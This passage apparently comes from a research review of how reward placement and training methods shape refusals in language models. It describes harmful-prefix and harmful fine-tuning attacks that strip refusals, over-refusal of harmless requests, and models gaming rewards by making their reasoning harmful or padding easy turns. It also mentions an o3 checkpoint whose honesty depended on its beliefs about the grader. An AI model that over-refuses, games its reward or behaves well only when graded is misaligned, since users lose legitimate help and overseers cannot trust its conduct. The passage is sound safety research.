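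Real models don't fit the assumption exactly. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5, a token still provides half the maximum signal, and a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long. The argument therefore explains why a model learns less from later tokens, but not why it would learn almost nothing from them.

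The proof covers imitation and DPO, but the same factor appears in GRPO, multiplied by the advantage. GRPO gives every token equal credit, but this factor makes the learning signal differ between tokens. If the refusal in the table has an advantage of 1.73, the signal for "I" is 0.95 × 1.73, or 1.64, while the signal for "that" is 0.03.

### Recovering partway through a response

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, protecting only the opening of a response leaves the rest vulnerable. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, two chat models went on to write harmful content more than 75 per cent of the time.

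The researchers then further trained three copies of Llama-2. The first learned from ordinary refusals. The second learned to refuse after a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues had proposed. For the third, they tried a harmful passage at each of 32 places in every refusal, found where the model was most likely to continue it, and trained the model to return to refusing from there. The table shows how often each copy produced harmful content. The lower figure in each range is for harmful passages of 25 tokens, and the higher is for passages of 100.

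| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the weakest point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The order of training examples can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduced the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. So training doesn't have to concentrate on the opening of a response, although it tends to.

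### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so they can consider a request before refusing it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. For harmful requests, the grader scored only the safety of the final answer, and the reasoning was scored only for its format.

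The researchers first trained the model on harmful requests alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests as well. Refusing is a safe response to every harmful request, so the training did not reward the model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers fixed this by adding harmless requests, including some that only looked dangerous, and rewarding helpful answers to them.

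The resulting model varied the length of its reasoning with the type of request, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it might not be qualified to give. It also balanced safety and helpfulness better than models trained on the same requests by imitation, by DPO, or by reward without reasoning. It was trained with one score per response, so it didn't need step rewards to learn to distinguish between requests.

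OpenAI changed what the score measured. Its earlier safety training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1 and depend on the final response, and the new reward is their product. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The old reward could be the same for both refusals, but the new one is higher for the more useful refusal.

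Yuan and colleagues compared the two rewards on otherwise matched models. The new reward improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on others. On openly malicious requests, safe responses became more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale. Human reviewers considered 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, and 87 per cent of the old model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 per cent. Both models got their reward after the whole response, so the improvement came from what the reward measured, not when it arrived.

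### Separate scores for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tested the placement of reward more directly. They wanted a model to think through the dangerous reading of a request and still answer safely, in the hope that this would help it recognise harmless requests. On harmful requests, they therefore rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a limit of 0.3, and safety in the answer. They compared three ways of assigning these scores:

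- The score for the answer applied to every token, and the reasoning had no score.
- The sum of the two scores applied to every token.
- The reasoning score applied only to reasoning tokens, and the answer score only to answer tokens.

If one response scores 0.3 for reasoning and 0.6 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 0.9, both total 0.9. GRPO then gives both an advantage of 0, so the pair provides no training signal. When reasoning and answers are compared separately, the first response gets an advantage of 1 for its reasoning and −1 for its answer, and the second gets the reverse, so training can reinforce the better part of each.

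All three versions started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table's overall score combines the share of attacks the model resisted with the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests it answered. For the last column, Kim and Kumar gave the model clearly harmful requests and replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. The column shows how safe its answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

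| Reward | Overall score | Answer safety after harmful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score on all tokens | 0.892 | 0.869 |
| Sum of scores on all tokens | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Separate scores | 0.930 | 0.901 |

The fairest test of placement compares the sum with the separate scores, since the answer-only version also lacks the reward for reasoning. They differ by only 0.02 in the overall score and 0.007 in the last column. Each row describes one model made by averaging the weights from four training runs, so the figures don't show how much results vary. The overall score is a quadratic mean, which gives slightly higher scores to uneven results. For example, a model that resists every attack but answers only 80 per cent of harmless requests scores 0.906, more than one that reaches 90 per cent on both.

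The difference was clearer during training. When every token received the sum of the scores, the answers soon became about as safe as they could be, and the model kept gaining reward by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers to them less helpful. With separate scores, harmful reasoning increased only to a limited extent, and the answers stayed safe. In both cases the reward came after the full response, so the experiment changed which tokens got credit but not how long the reward was delayed.

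### Rewarding the last turn or every turn

Reward placement also matters when someone spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. They rewarded only the last turn, where the harmful request came.

In the version that used a simple rule to check the decision, a Llama model's average rate of safe responses rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent across five tests. Its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests also rose, from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent in one test and from 30.0 to 54.4 per cent in another. When the researchers spread the reward over all the turns instead, the model became less safe but refused fewer harmless requests. Ma and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model towards complying indiscriminately, because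 the early turns are harmless and easy to answer.

Denser reward therefore reduced safety in Ma and colleagues' experiment, whereas separate scores seemed to help slightly in Kim and Kumar's. One likely reason is that Kim and Kumar scored each part of the response on something different, while Ma and colleagues divided one result among turns that had little to do with it.

Even when reward comes only at the end of a conversation, a model can misuse the earlier turns. When Ma and colleagues limited only the total length of a conversation, the model learned to write long replies to the easy early messages until it ran out of space for the hard ones. A separate limit for each turn stopped this.

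### Where refusal sits in the network

Training methods also affect which parts of a network produce a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models in three ways. Models imitated safe responses in the first, imitated responses with written reasoning in the second, and learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses in the third, called ORPO. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful response, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

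| Model | Before safety training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preferences (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

The researchers identified each model's refusal circuit, the components that most affect whether it refuses, by swapping internal activity between harmful and harmless requests and measuring the effect. In Llama, one component had a dominant influence after imitation training and worked against refusal, while preference training spread influence more widely. In Gemma, both methods spread influence fairly evenly, and training with reasoning made it uneven.

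An even spread could keep an attacker from disabling refusal by changing one component, but both Gemma models with evenly spread circuits refused about a third of harmless requests. The Gemma model trained with reasoning refused almost none. Preference training used a different mix of examples from the other two methods, which may explain some of the differences. All three methods used fixed examples instead of rewards for the models' own responses, so Nguyen and colleagues' results don't show whether sparse or dense reward spreads refusal more widely.

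### Losing refusal as a form of extinction

Further training can quickly remove refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of the answer. This fits Lyu and colleagues' argument, because a model that nearly always refuses gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the learning signal there is close to its maximum.

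If this loss resembled extinction in animals, how long a model's refusals last might depend on how they were rewarded. The partial reinforcement extinction effect would predict that refusals last longer if only some correct ones were rewarded. Behavioural momentum theory would predict that they resist disruption better if they were rewarded more often.

The analogy to extinction is loose, because Qi and colleagues trained the model to do the opposite of refusing. Earlier studies they cite found that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals. This is closer to extinction, because nothing in the data favours harmful answers. But harmful requests may never come up in such training, while an animal in extinction keeps responding without reward.

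Intermittent reward also affects a model trained with GRPO differently from an animal. Suppose a model always refuses a harmful request, and a trainer rewards two of four refusals at random. Those two get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, so on average training pushes the model neither towards refusing nor away from it, and the reward adds only noise. If the trainer rewards all four, the model learns nothing more, so frequent reward doesn't make the refusals more durable either.

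Qi and colleagues didn't test either prediction, because they didn't vary how often the model had earned rewards for refusing. To test the predictions directly, researchers could reward one group of models for every correct refusal and another for a random half of them, until both groups refused equally often. They would then train some models from each group on harmful answers and others on harmless data, and count the updates before refusals fell by half.

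The reward schedule may matter less than which tokens further training can change. Qi and colleagues found that refusals lasted longer when they limited how much further training could change the first few tokens of a response.

### A refusal reflex or a goal of avoiding harm

A model may refuse by reflex, because a request or the start of its own response matches a familiar pattern. A model with a goal of avoiding harm would instead adjust its behaviour to the likely harm, even where refusing wouldn't prevent it. Both models would earn full reward on openly harmful requests, so telling them apart requires testing them in other circumstances.

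One such change is to reword a request. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. This looks like a reflex, although wording can also be evidence of what someone intends. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with the newer reward, withheld the details even when the request read like an engineering problem.

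The opposite test uses harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer program. A model that refuses these may be reacting to the words, or it may be cautious and have misunderstood the question. Researchers should therefore first check that the model can explain what the question means.

Ma and colleagues also tested the models by overruling their decisions. They replaced the assessment and decision in each response and let the model write only the reply. When the inserted decision was to refuse, even models without the new training replied safely. When it was to comply, those models often gave harmful replies, while the trained ones mostly stayed safe. The new training therefore taught the models more than how to choose the right label, though what it added could still be a second reflex that operates in the reply.

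A model can carry information that its response is harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce a chatbot's turn at different points in harmful responses and examined the network's internal activity there. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished it from a harmless one. This makes it less likely that a model continues a harmful answer because it failed to recognise the harm, and it shows that recognising harm isn't the same as having a goal of avoiding it.

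A stronger test would use a situation in which refusing to act leads to harm. For example, researchers could put a model in charge of a simulated pump that will overflow unless the model closes a valve. A model that has learned only to refuse might decline to operate dangerous equipment, while one that aims to avoid harm should close the valve. The researchers would first have to confirm that both models could operate the valve in an ordinary task.

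Even a model that closed the valve might have done so because it expected a grader to reward it, just as the o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. Researchers could check this the same way, by teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards safe behaviour and another that it rewards complying with every request. If the model's goal is to avoid harm, both copies should refuse harmful requests about equally often.
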